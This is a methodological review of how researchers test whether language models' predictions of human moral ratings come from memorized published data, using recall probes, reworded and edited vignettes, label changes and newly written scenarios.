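The most direct test of answer exposure is to ask the model for the result. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reanalyze the data of 180 published studies. Because the studies' results might have been in its training data, they also gave the model, in a separate session, only the reference for each paper and the claim at issue. They asked whether it knew the paper, what the paper had found, and what the test statistic and sample size were. They told it not to guess and allowed "unknown" as an answer.

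The model identified 14 of the papers as familiar. None of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the published value in Cohen's d (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation). A model's claim to remember a paper is therefore poor evidence that it remembers the result. The study does not report how many effect sizes the model gave. If the guesses and the true values were both spread evenly between 0 and 1, about a third of the guesses would be within 0.20 by chance. Since none were, the model probably answered "unknown" most of the time.

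The result makes it unlikely that the model copied remembered numbers into its reanalyses. Memory could still have had a weaker influence, and Holtdirk and colleagues acknowledge that having read a study could help a model choose a suitable analysis. A vague memory could help even more when the task is to predict human answers, because a rough idea of the result is enough to rank an item.

A correct answer also doesn't prove that a model remembers the result. In *BioStudyBench*, Li, Karim and Gensbigler (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers that first appeared after its training cutoff. The model reported no knowledge of the findings of 1,814 papers. For these papers, it got the direction and statistical significance right for 81% of the non-null findings but only 17% of the null ones, apparently because it mainly predicted an effect in the obvious direction.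 For the other 317 papers, it was unsure whether it knew the finding, and it matched 95% of the non-null results. It had almost certainly read none of these papers, so apparent recognition may only mean that a result is easy to predict. Its numerical guesses fell inside the published 95% confidence interval about half the time, so even a roughly correct number is weak evidence of memory.

Few studies seem to have tested whether models recall the human answers to moral vignettes or polls. Dillion and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and *Plausible but Not Valid* tested only whether models recall the wording of the questions.

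A researcher could easily test whether a model remembers the results by asking for a detail that good judgment cannot supply. A model that predicts human judgments well might put the elevator sentence near −2, but it would give the exact mean of −2.08 only through memory or luck. If its predictions were spread evenly over half a point on either side of the true mean, about one in 100 would match to two decimals by luck, or one or two of Mickelberg's 160 sentences. Ten exact matches would be strong evidence that the model had retained the table. If there were none, the model might still have retained approximate results.

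### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

Some researchers try to keep a model from using what it remembers by instructing it, for example, to answer as if a study had not yet come out. This is a weak control because the instruction shifts the probabilities of the words that follow but does not remove what the model learned in training. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which such instructions failed. In one, models told to assume an earlier cutoff still used later knowledge when it was causally relevant to the question. In the other, models told to respect a historical boundary still recalled memorized figures.

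In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in simulated survey respondents. They collected obscure but real supplements, skincare ingredients, food additives, household chemicals, brands and civic organizations, and invented a fake item with a similar name for each, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. They discarded any fake item that one of the tested models claimed to recognize. The prompt described a person with little knowledge of the area, stated that this person had never heard of the item, and asked for a rating from 1 to 7.

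If the instruction had worked, the real items and their twins should have received about the same ratings. Across 88 pairs and five models, real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their twins (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41). This effect is modest compared with the difference of at least 2.8 points between items with good and bad records when the prompt described an expert who was free to use the model's knowledge.

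Asking the simulated person whether they knew the real item would not have exposed the problem. In a separate check, two of the models each answered 96 such questions, and the simulated person denied knowing the item every time.

For real items with a bad record, the average difference was only 0.08 points because two opposite effects nearly canceled out. Household chemicals and food additives scored 0.36 points below their twins, on scales that dealt fairly directly with their hazards, while brands and organizations scored 0.44 points above theirs. Lee and colleagues split the items this way only after seeing the average, so the finding needs confirming. It suggests that a researcher who checks only the overall average could entirely miss the influence of prior knowledge.

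Part of the gap may not come from remembered facts. Real names may sound more real than invented ones, and people who had never heard of either might prefer them too, but the study had no human comparison group to test this. Sounding real wouldn't explain why hazardous chemicals scored lower than their twins, although a name can also sound toxic. Either way, the instruction did not make the models rate items as if they knew nothing about them. A researcher who wants predictions that don't draw on Mickelberg's table needs a model that wasn't trained on it, or sentences that aren't in it.

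## Rewording published vignettes

Changing a few words in one of Mickelberg's sentences produces a sentence that isn't in the published table. This is less work than writing a new vignette. It also keeps the topic, length and style the same, so a researcher can compare a model's ratings of the two versions directly. The interpretation of any difference in ratings depends on whether the new wording also changed the meaning.

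### What the two kinds of rewording can show

A meaning-preserving paraphrase of the elevator sentence might describe someone who shuts the elevator before the old person next door can step in. People's average rating should stay near −2.08, apart from sampling noise, so an accurate model's should too. A meaning-changing edit alters the act, often with a single word. If the person shuts out a mugger instead of an elderly neighbor, most people will probably approve, and an accurate model's rating should rise as much as theirs.

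With h again for people's average rating and m for the model's, and h′ and m′ for their ratings of the new version, the model's error in predicting the change is

|(m′ − m) − (h′ − h)|.

For a paraphrase, h′ − h is close to zero, so any change in the model's rating is an error. For an edit, a model that repeats its old rating has an error as large as the change in people's ratings. If people rate closing the door on the mugger at 1.5, a model that repeats its old rating of −2 misses a change of about 3.6 points.

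| What the model's rating depends on | After a paraphrase | After a meaning-changing edit |
|---|---|---|
| What the act is and how people judge such acts | Stays put | Moves as people's ratings move |
| A remembered rating, triggered by familiar words | Becomes less accurate once the familiar words are gone | Stays near the old rating while most of the words remain |
| A remembered rating, triggered by the meaning | Stays put | Depends on what else the model has learned |
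| Details that should not matter, such as option labels | Moves | Moves, but out of step with people |

A model that gives a similar rating after a paraphrase may therefore still be relying on memory. In the experiments with Olmo 3, training on reworded test items raised the score on the originals, so rewording does not reliably remove the effect of contamination. Editing a vignette so that its published rating is no longer correct makes a stronger test, because a model that relies on that rating will answer wrongly. But a model might also fail to follow an edit because it overlooked the changed word, which can happen even in a sentence it has never seen.

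### When only the labels change

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, changed the text around each dilemma but not its description. They started from a 2024 study in which Takemoto asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and reported that the models shared several human preferences. The prompts in that study labeled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". Oh and Demberg replaced these labels with "(A)" and "(B)", swapped the labels, swapped the outcomes, and made small changes such as turning the last instruction into a question. They used 16 versions of each prompt, all with the same two outcomes.

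Replacing the case numbers with letters changed 53% of the valid answers from Llama 2 7B, 38% from Mistral 7B, 36% from Llama 3 8B and 20% from Llama 3.1 70B. The 70B model gave the same answer to all 16 versions for 12.6% of the scenarios, while each of the other three did so for at most 1.3%.

Some of the models chose mostly by label. When the options were labeled with letters, Llama 2 7B almost always chose (B) or declined to choose. In a balanced experiment, a model with this habit would appear to have no preferences, but Takemoto's program had distributed the attributes unevenly between the two labels. By Oh and Demberg's count, choosing Case 1 meant favoring pets over humans in 6,278 scenarios and humans over pets in 2,039. A model that always chose Case 1 would have seemed to prefer pets about three times out of four. Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of scenarios before measuring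 the changes reported above.

Memory of published answers doesn't explain these changes well. A program generated the scenarios by combining attributes, so most had probably never appeared with human answers attached. A model that remembered the general finding that people would rather spare humans than pets should have picked the humans whichever label they had. The labels carry no information about the outcomes, so if a model's answer depends on them, either the model had no firm preference or a habit overrode it.

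Memory could even explain some of the stability. Oh and Demberg compared answers to the original prompt with answers to two altered ones at a time. Llama 3.1 70B's three answers were not all the same in 16% of scenarios on average when the outcomes differed only in whether humans or pets would die, and in 70% when the outcomes differed only in gender, close to the 75% expected from coin flips. The model was most consistent where the human preference is best known, and it could have learned that preference from the published study or from almost anything else people have written.

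A control experiment showed that the larger models understood the task. When one outcome killed a group and the other spared it, Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare the group 99% of the time with case numbers and 94% with letters. Llama 2 7B did so 90% of the time with case numbers but only 51% with letters, which is chance. Listing (B) before (A) lowered even the 70B model's accuracy to 79%. Oh and Demberg suspect that this order was rare in the models' training data. If so, familiarity with the format, rather than with the dilemmas, affected the score.

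They conclude that the models are incapable of moral reasoning in dilemmas, but the results don't support so strong a claim. They tried the altered prompts only on open models, most of them small, and the largest was the most consistent. The models' word choice was also partly random, so some answers would have changed even if the prompt had not. And when a model must choose between two outcomes and favors one by only 51% to 49%, a small shift can reverse its answer, while the same shift would only slightly change a rating on a nine-point scale.

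A paraphrase test for contamination needs a comparison with changes unrelated to memory, such as new labels. If a model's accuracy falls by ten points after a paraphrase and by nine after new labels, memory of the wording can explain very little of the fall. The drop in accuracy that Reddy M and Karmakar reported on reworded ethics questions is hard to attribute to memory for the same reason.

A paraphrase test also needs evidence that people's answers stay the same when the wording changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to alter posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Some versions dropped a sentence or changed a trivial detail, others switched the narrator's point of view, and others added a line designed to shift the blame. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered posts. Both judged that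 every post kept its central conflict, and 94% of the posts passed all the checks, which also covered unintended changes and natural wording. But a larger sample of readers could still blame the narrator more after a change that leaves the central conflict intact. A line designed to shift the blame may well do so for people too, in which case a model that predicts their judgments should change its answer.

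Measuring people's answers to both versions solves this. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) does something similar for changes of context, surveying 132 people on 20 scenarios. It treats the share of people who choose an action as the counterpart of a model's probability of choosing it, so the same formulas measure how much context changes the share and the probability.

### The argument from wording

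Schröder and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect models to fail when an edit changes the meaning. Their argument has four premises:

1. A language model receives all its input as sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it learns only from such sequences.
2. We can expect a trained model to do well on new data if they resemble the training data, for example because both come from the same source.
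3. For a language model, resemblance means having similar tokens. Similarity of meaning or of task is not enough.
4. Researchers who simulate people in a new study need the model to respond to the meaning of new material as people would.

They conclude that researchers should not expect a language model to simulate people in new studies.

The first premise is true of the text models under discussion, since later training on instructions and ratings also uses text. The second premise is reasonable, but it describes one situation in which success is likely. It doesn't follow that a model will fail in every other situation, only that success there isn't guaranteed.

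The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which is the weakest. Training a model to predict the next word rewards it for distinguishing sentences that look alike when different words tend to follow them. For example, "to shame him" and "to shave him" differ by one letter, but a story continues very differently after each. Training also rewards a model for treating differently worded sentences alike when similar text follows.

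Schröder and colleagues cite two kinds of failure in support. Earlier language models often treated "good" and "bad" as nearly the same. Some models that did well on stories testing whether they could track a character's beliefs gave absurd answers after a small change, such as making a container transparent. But Schröder and colleagues also say that errors with negations and opposites have become rarer in larger models, which is evidence against treating the third premise as a permanent limit.

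The fourth premise is right about what researchers need, but new cases vary in how far they are from the training data. A new sentence about a neighbor and an elevator is not far from it, but an experiment with an unfamiliar procedure may be.

### A proof that human behavior is too hard to learn

As further support, Schröder and colleagues cite a mathematical proof by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. The proof concerns an imaginary engineer who can collect error-free examples of how people behave in different situations. From these examples, the engineer must find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that picks humanlike behavior a little more often than chance:

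Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, Bₛ is the set of things people might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviors. The margin ε(n) can shrink as the length n of the situation's description grows, but not too fast. The engineer only needs to succeed with non-negligible probability.

The proof works by contradiction. It relies on an earlier result that a certain puzzle is intractable, meaning that no method can solve large cases in a realistic amount of time. The solver gets examples of inputs and outputs and must decide whether some short program predicts every output or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Suppose the engineer had a fast method for learning from examples. Anyone could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones to see whether it beat guessing. That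 would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so the fast method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that AI systems built in the near future will not even approximately match human behavior. They mention replacing participants in psychology experiments with AI as one mistake that follows from thinking otherwise.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified a gap in the proof. The puzzle's examples can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, whereas the engineer's examples come from human behavior, which is highly structured. A method could therefore work on human behavior and fail on the puzzle without contradiction. If the proof were sound, replacing human behavior with labeled photographs would show that no program can learn to classify ImageNet, an image collection on which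 programs have succeeded, or even to tell dark images from bright ones. Guerzhoy adds that every learning method has built-in tendencies that make some patterns easier to learn, and that these may suit human behavior.

According to Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the proof establishes that there are some efficiently sampled functions that systems of this kind can't learn. Whether human behavior is one of them remains open, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that it is learnable.

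The objection seems correct, and it means the proof has no bearing on moral ratings. Schröder and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from it, that a model must respond differently from people to some inputs. This is surely true of any predictor, but it gives no reason to think that short moral vignettes are among those inputs.

### Thirty sentences with a few words changed

Schröder and colleagues tested their prediction on 30 of the 464 scenarios from the 2023 study. They put the sentences into a common format, so that a sentence about seeing a man whip his pony became one about "Person X" whipping his pony. They then wrote a second version of each sentence that kept most of the words but changed the meaning.

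| Original and edited act | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win → running on the course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
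| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbor → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Driving an hour → a second out of the way to pick up a friend | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

They recruited 400 people in the United States and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the edited sentences, again from −4 to 4. The instructions warned that some behaviors might seem bizarre but were not errors. Four models received the same instructions, along with some example scenarios and their ratings, and rated the sentences ten times. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of that Llama model further trained on people's answers in psychology experiments.

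| | Correlation with people, original sentences | Correlation with people, edited sentences | Correlation between own original and edited ratings | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | .54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .97 | .46 | .89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | .99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | .80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | .83 | 1.25 |

The models' scores on the original sentences are less impressive than they look because the set contained no middling acts: every human average was either below −1.9 or at least 2.4. Based on the published averages, a model that gave every good act one rating and every bad act another would have had a correlation of .99. The common format also reworded the sentences slightly without changing their meaning, and the models' scores stayed high. This is only weak evidence that the models did not depend on the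 exact published wording, because most of each sentence was unchanged.

People's ratings of the original and edited sentences correlated at .54. A researcher could therefore have scored .54 on the edited sentences by repeating the old ratings, just as a carry-forward baseline repeats an old poll. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini did no better than that, and Llama and Centaur did only slightly better.

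The correlation fell partly because the human averages covered a narrower range. The edits made many acts nearly neutral, and the standard deviation of the human averages dropped from about 2.9 to 1.3, which lowers a correlation even if the errors stay the same size. But based on the published ratings, GPT-4o-mini's average error also rose, from 0.9 points on the original sentences to 2.8 on the edited ones. Rating every edited sentence as neutral would have given an average error of only 1.1. The edits changed the sign of the average human rating on eight sentences but never changed the sign of GPT-4o-mini's rating.

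*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes the models as giving nearly identical ratings to both versions. That is accurate for GPT-4o-mini, but Llama's and Centaur's ratings shifted more than half as much as people's did on average. After Schröder and colleagues corrected for running several tests, the correlation between original and edited ratings was not significantly higher for these two models than for people. Both models still responded to the edits differently from people. When the researchers predicted the edited ratings from the original ones, separate lines for people and for the model fitted significantly better than a shared line (p = .007 for Llama and .003 for Centaur).

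The experiment doesn't show whether memory caused the failures. A model that had retained the published ratings would stay near them when most of the words were the same, but a model without that memory might do the same if it treated an unlikely sentence as a misprint of a likelier one, or relied mainly on words such as "kill" and "rescue". The experiment lacks a control set of unpublished sentences edited in the same way. If models failed just as often on those, exposure to the published sentences would not be the cause.

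### A reply with clearer sentences

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, argued that the edited sentences were partly to blame. Some were hard to understand, such as one in which Person X rescues a tree from an injured kitten. If people don't know what a sentence means, their average rating is a poor standard for judging a model's predictions.

For their own test, they rewrote 72 of the original scenarios, changing how much help or harm the act caused, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the person acted intentionally. The 2023 study had suggested that models detect these features easily. A sample of 727 people, representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity, supplied the human ratings. The four models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B.

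| Model | Correlation, original | Correlation, rewritten | Mean squared error, original | Mean squared error, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .97 | .89 | 1.56 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .97 | .94 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5 | .98 | .95 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Qwen-3-32B | .97 | .95 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Mean squared error averages the squared errors, so it gives extra weight to large ones. Every model did slightly worse on the rewritten scenarios by both measures, but the average absolute error was only 0.08 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.20). The difference is not statistically significant, and the interval makes a gap of more than 0.2 points unlikely.

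The correlations suggest a somewhat larger decline. The share of the variation in people's ratings that a model's ratings don't explain (1 − r²) rose from about 4% to 10% for GPT-5 and from 6% to 21% for GPT-3.5. A narrower range of human ratings could account for some of the increase, as it did for Schröder's sentences.

None of the models reached the human ceiling. When Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split their human sample in half, the two halves' averages for a scenario differed by 0.23 points on average. Qwen-3-32B had the smallest errors of the four models, and its typical error on the rewritten scenarios was about 0.8 points (the square root of 0.61).

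People also rated Schröder's 60 sentences for morality and for how confusing they were. The average confusion rating was 2.70 for Schröder's edited sentences, compared with 1.58 for the 72 rewritten scenarios and about 1.45 for the originals in both sets. People's moral ratings also varied more for Schröder's edited sentences, with an average standard deviation of 1.66, compared with 1.37 for the rewritten scenarios. Across all the scenarios, models made larger errors where people were more confused.

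With the new ratings, the four models' average error was 1.08 points higher on Schröder's edited sentences than on the originals. To see how much of this gap came from unclear wording, Dillion and colleagues fitted an equation to the 30 pairs:

increase in error = b + c₁ × (increase in confusion) + c₂ × (increase in disagreement).

The number b estimates the gap for a pair whose two versions are equally clear and equally divisive. Adjusting for confusion alone reduced the gap from 1.08 to 0.63 points, which was still statistically significant. Adjusting for disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44, which was not significant (p = .18). The paper concluded that the sentences were probably responsible for much of the poor performance.

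Researchers could also use the newer models to identify and discard unclear edits before paying for human ratings. GPT-5's predictions of how confusing people would find each sentence correlated at .81 with people's ratings, compared with .31 for GPT-3.5.

### How much the reply settles

The adjusted gap of 0.44 has a confidence interval from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no gap and with one as large as the gap before adjustment. They therefore don't show that the models did equally well on both versions. Thirty pairs are too few for a precise estimate. Most of the edited sentences were also more confusing than their originals, so the estimate for equally clear pairs relies on few direct examples.

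Adjusting for disagreement may remove some of the difficulty that the test should measure. People can disagree about a clear sentence because there are reasons both for and against the act it describes. In Schröder's data, people disagreed most about the sentence on campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners, with a standard deviation of 2.93. GPT-4o-mini also made its largest error on that sentence, at more than 5 points. Few readers would find the sentence confusing, but the adjustment partly discounts the error because people disagreed. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that human disagreement can reflect real controversy as well as noise, and that poor performance on divisive scenarios is itself a limitation.

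Sampling noise explains little of the result in Schröder's own data. With about 187 people rating each version, the average rating of an edited sentence had a standard error of roughly 0.16 points. Average ratings from two groups of that size should correlate at about .98, even over the narrow range of the edited sentences, while the highest correlation for any model was .64. Confusion could, however, have split people between different readings. Laying off a squad of surrendering enemy troops had an average rating of 0.04, which may combine people who pictured a dismissal with people who pictured something worse. A model whose rating reflects only one reading will be far from that average, though its rating may be close to those many people gave.

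Unclear wording probably doesn't explain all the failures, because some involved sentences that are easy to understand. Running on the course during a marathon in order to win is normal, but GPT-4o-mini rated it −3.9, as harshly as cheating. It also gave 3.74 to a person who finds an expensive briefcase and looks for its key, almost the same rating as for someone who looks for its owner.

GPT-4o-mini was tested in both experiments, and its correlation with human responses was .53 on Schröder's edited sentences and .94 on the rewritten scenarios, so the age of the models can't account for the different results either. For GPT-3.5, the correlations were .46 and .89. The sentences probably account for most of the difference, although Schröder and colleagues also gave the models examples and a warning about strange content, which the prompts in the reply did not include.

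The reply's correlations are more impressive the more the rewriting changed people's ratings. For Schröder's sentences, repeating the old human ratings would have produced a correlation of only .54. But if a rewritten scenario still describes a theft and people still condemn it, the old ratings would predict the new ones well, and a model that had memorized them might too. The features that Dillion and colleagues changed should affect people's ratings, but the correlation between people's old and new ratings would show by how much. The rewritten scenarios also share their topics and one-sentence format with items that were online for years, so success on them is better evidence that a model can predict ratings of similar sentences than that it can predict ratings of unfamiliar kinds of dilemmas.

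Each team also wrote its own test material. Three of the people who wrote the reply had worked on the 2023 study whose findings were in dispute, and Schröder and colleagues had predicted the failures before choosing their edits. Neither set is a random sample of the ways a vignette can change, so the difference between .53 and .94 partly reflects who wrote the material. A fairer test would have people with no stake in the outcome write the edits, and would set the rules for discarding unclear ones before any model rated them.

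On balance, the reply makes it unlikely that memorized ratings alone produced the high scores in the 2023 study. Models relying only on those ratings would have predicted ratings for 72 changed acts poorly, unless people's ratings hardly changed. Schröder's results are good evidence that two cheap or older OpenAI models often failed to account for a small change that reversed the moral meaning of a sentence. They are weaker evidence against Llama and Centaur, which responded to many of the edits, and they don't support a claim about language models in general.

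The newest model in either experiment is a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. The figure of 1.08 is an average over all four models in the reply, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 handled Schröder's sentences better than GPT-3.5 did. Running the same 30 pairs on a newer model would be easy, but the results would be hard to interpret. Schröder and colleagues printed every edited sentence beside its average human rating, and a model trained since then may have been trained on that table.

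## Writing new scenarios and collecting new human answers

If a researcher writes a scenario that has never been online and asks people to judge it, no model can have learned its rating from a published table. This takes more work than reusing old material, and most researchers start from ready-made cases. Of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, 66 used a fixed set of cases. Artificial dilemmas such as trolley problems appeared in 37, staged everyday situations in 24, and real-life cases in 14. A fixed set can be new when researchers first use it, but later models may have trained on it.

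### Four senses of "novel"

A scenario can be new in one respect and old in others.

| What is new | Example | What a model could still carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | Someone lets the elevator shut just as the old woman from next door reaches it | The rating of the published elevator sentence |
| The combination of familiar moral factors | A stranger offers Hank a million dollars to paint his neighbor's mailbox blue without asking | How people usually weigh property, permission and benefit |
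| The subject matter | A beekeeper leaves her hives beside a stranger's orchard overnight while the trees are in bloom | General norms about using other people's property |
| The lack of a settled norm | A woman has a computer copy her dead brother's voice so that it can read bedtime stories to his children | Opinions on related matters, which may point in different directions |

A model that does well on new wording may still do badly on the voice example. The 72 rewritten scenarios in Dillion and colleagues' reply, for instance, had new wording and some new combinations of factors, but familiar subjects.

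Researchers can't tell from a scenario's text alone whether people have a settled norm for it. They have to ask people and look for divided answers, low confidence, or answers that change a week later. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, which also includes the mailbox case, tried to get around existing norms by inventing a rule against cannonballing into a summer camp's pool. In one version, the rule protects artwork from splashes, and a child too small to make much noise still makes a big splash. About 32% of people would let her jump. In another, the rule protects an art class from noise, and a child is escaping a bee. About 70% would let her jump. Although the rule was new, people already knew the idea that an emergency excuses breaking a rule, so these vignettes are closer to new combinations of familiar factors.

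### Building a clean set

The researcher first decides which cases the score should represent. One way is to list every combination of the factors that matter, which also lets the researcher draw test items at random from the full list. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) started with a causal diagram of a dilemma. GPT-4 filled in the details, and a program joined the pieces into a story. The factors included whether the harm was a means to the good outcome or a side effect of it, and whether it was avoidable or would have happened anyway.

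A template controls the factors, but it can also spell out what people normally have to work out from the story. One of these dilemmas, about a project to remove graffiti, states that covering up valuable murals is "a means" to that end, so a model doesn't have to infer it.

Writing scenarios by hand makes them more natural but gives researchers less control. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches. They chose six acts, including euthanasia, stealing and lying out of self-interest, and used GPT-4 and manual rewriting to produce 50 versions of each. They then asked 101 people, in six groups, whether they would blame the person who acted, support them or stay neutral. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night, and 59% supported the farmer.

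That percentage probably comes from 10 out of 17 people, since 101 people in six groups makes about 17 per group. Seventeen answers are usually enough to identify a clear favorite. But if the population is split 45% to 40% between two answers, a second group of 17 could easily favor a different answer than the first. A model would then lose a point for disagreeing with a result that might not replicate.

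When Morlat and colleagues prompted small and medium-sized open models for a verdict, the models matched the human majority about 30% of the time, roughly what random guessing among three options would achieve. A system the researchers fitted to the human judgments reached about 60%. The low score for direct prompting doesn't show that models' high scores elsewhere came from memory, because the scenarios were deliberately ambiguous and the researchers had no equally difficult old scenarios for comparison.

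Before testing any model, a researcher should also discard scenarios that people find unclear. To identify them, the researcher can ask participants to rate how confusing each scenario is and answer a simple question about what happened. The scenarios and answers should stay off the web until the tests are finished.

### How a new set can still mislead

Scenarios written by a model may be easier for models to judge. A model tends to produce typical situations in typical language, often with words that make the expected verdict obvious. It may also reproduce a published vignette that the researcher doesn't recognize. These effects could help the model that wrote the scenarios, and models closely related to it, the most. A researcher can check for this by having people write half of the scenarios and comparing each model's errors on the two halves.

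Scenarios also stop being new once researchers publish them. Jin and colleagues' paper and Mickelberg's table both print vignettes beside people's answers. Testing a commercial model sends the scenarios to a company, and the terms of service determine whether the company may train on them. If researchers include a few rated examples in the prompt, as Dillion's and Schröder's teams did, the company receives those ratings too. Researchers can avoid sending this data to a company by running an open model on their own computers.

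The most common difficulty is probably that new scenarios are harder than old ones for reasons unrelated to memory. A researcher can reduce it by pairing each old scenario with a new one of similar average rating, spread of answers and length. For the elevator sentence, this means finding a new act that people rate at about −2, with a similar amount of disagreement.

Pairing won't catch everything that makes an average hard to guess. A further check is to recruit people who haven't seen the published ratings and ask them to guess the averages for both sets. If E is the average error, the part of the model's decline that greater difficulty doesn't explain is roughly

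(E_new − E_old) for the model − (E_new − E_old) for people.

Suppose the model's error rises from 0.4 points on old scenarios to 0.7 on new ones, while people's error rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The new scenarios seem to be 0.1 points harder, so the other 0.2 points of the model's increase may reflect its exposure to the old ones. This assumes that the new scenarios are harder for the model by the same amount as for people, which may not be true.

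### Hiding the facts that matter

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on both published and new scenarios. It measured the quality of moral reasoning, as judged by other people, not how well models predict human answers.

The researchers began with 12 vignettes from four published sources, including the well-known dilemma about Heinz, whose dying wife needs a drug he can't afford. Six models and 22 people without philosophical training listed the morally relevant features of the situation, gave each a weight, explained why it mattered, recommended an action, and named any further information they would want. For each vignette, the researchers kept only the best of the four to six human answers. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers and picked the better one on each of the five tasks.

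For the second experiment, the researchers selected 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o rewrite them with less morally loaded language. A moral philosopher chose the best 12. In one, a volunteer for a cat rescue inspects a home and decides it isn't suitable. The story includes details about recent rain, a passing train and the volunteer's height, and also that the family's three children are thin and wear threadbare clothes with holes. The volunteer's boss tells him to keep quiet about what he saw, and the question is whether he should do anything more. Professional philosophers also answered this time, and 586 new assessors compared the answers.

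The researchers summarized the comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each respondent a strength β such that

P(assessors prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

With the non-experts' strength set to zero, the published estimates for identifying relevant features translate into these percentages:

| Model | Preferred to non-experts, published vignettes | Preferred to non-experts, new scenarios |
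|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than the non-experts on any task, and each did better on at least one. On the new scenarios, three of the six models were worse than the non-experts at identifying relevant features, and two of those three were also worse at weighting them. No model differed significantly from the non-experts in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at naming missing information. The philosophers did no better than the non-experts. The change, which Kilov and colleagues call a "striking reversal", was limited to two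 of the five tasks and half of the models.

They suggest that overlap with the training data and the obvious cues in published vignettes both helped the models in the first experiment. Their design can't separate the two, because the second set of scenarios was new and also had more irrelevant detail and less loaded language. A better design would also add irrelevant details such as weather and wall colors to the Heinz dilemma, and strip the cat rescue story down to the facts that matter. If models did badly on the padded Heinz dilemma and well on the plain cat rescue story, distraction would be the main cause.

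The human answers also came from different people in the two experiments. Each model's score is relative to those answers, so better human answers in the second experiment would have lowered every model's score. GPT-4o's role in rewriting the stories may have helped the two OpenAI models. Neither fell significantly below the non-experts, but Llama 3.3 didn't either, so an advantage for the OpenAI models is only a possibility.

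The result is limited evidence of how well models predict human judgments. A model could overlook the children's clothes when listing relevant features and still correctly predict that most people would report the family, or it could produce an excellent list of features but misjudge how people would weigh them. The 12 scenarios are also no longer new, because Kilov and colleagues have published them in full.

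### Varying one moral factor at a time

Several researchers have tested whether the factors that change people's judgments also change models' answers. This helps detect memorization, because a model that has memorized only the average answer to a familiar story can't predict how that answer changes when one fact in the story is changed.

Jin and colleagues' set contains 148 vignettes about three rules: not cutting in line, not interfering with other people's property, and the invented rule about cannonballing. For the property rule, they varied the damage and the reason for causing it. 3% of people thought it was okay for a man to break all his neighbor's windows for a hundred dollars, but 87% thought it was okay for him to paint over a mural by the neighbor's daughter if a stranger would otherwise kill the man's son.

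The models had to predict whether people would mostly allow the rule to be broken. Jin and colleagues got the best results by having InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, reason through considerations such as the purpose of the rule and who would gain or lose. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 6.2 points higher than the best existing model's. Accuracy would be misleading because a program that always upheld the rule would be right on 61% of the vignettes and 80% of those about property. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that a later system, which combined GPT-4 with factors from moral psychology, scored about 20 points higher than the previous best. Jin and colleagues thought their situations were unlikely to be in any model's training data, but the property cases go back to a 2018 study, so some may have been.

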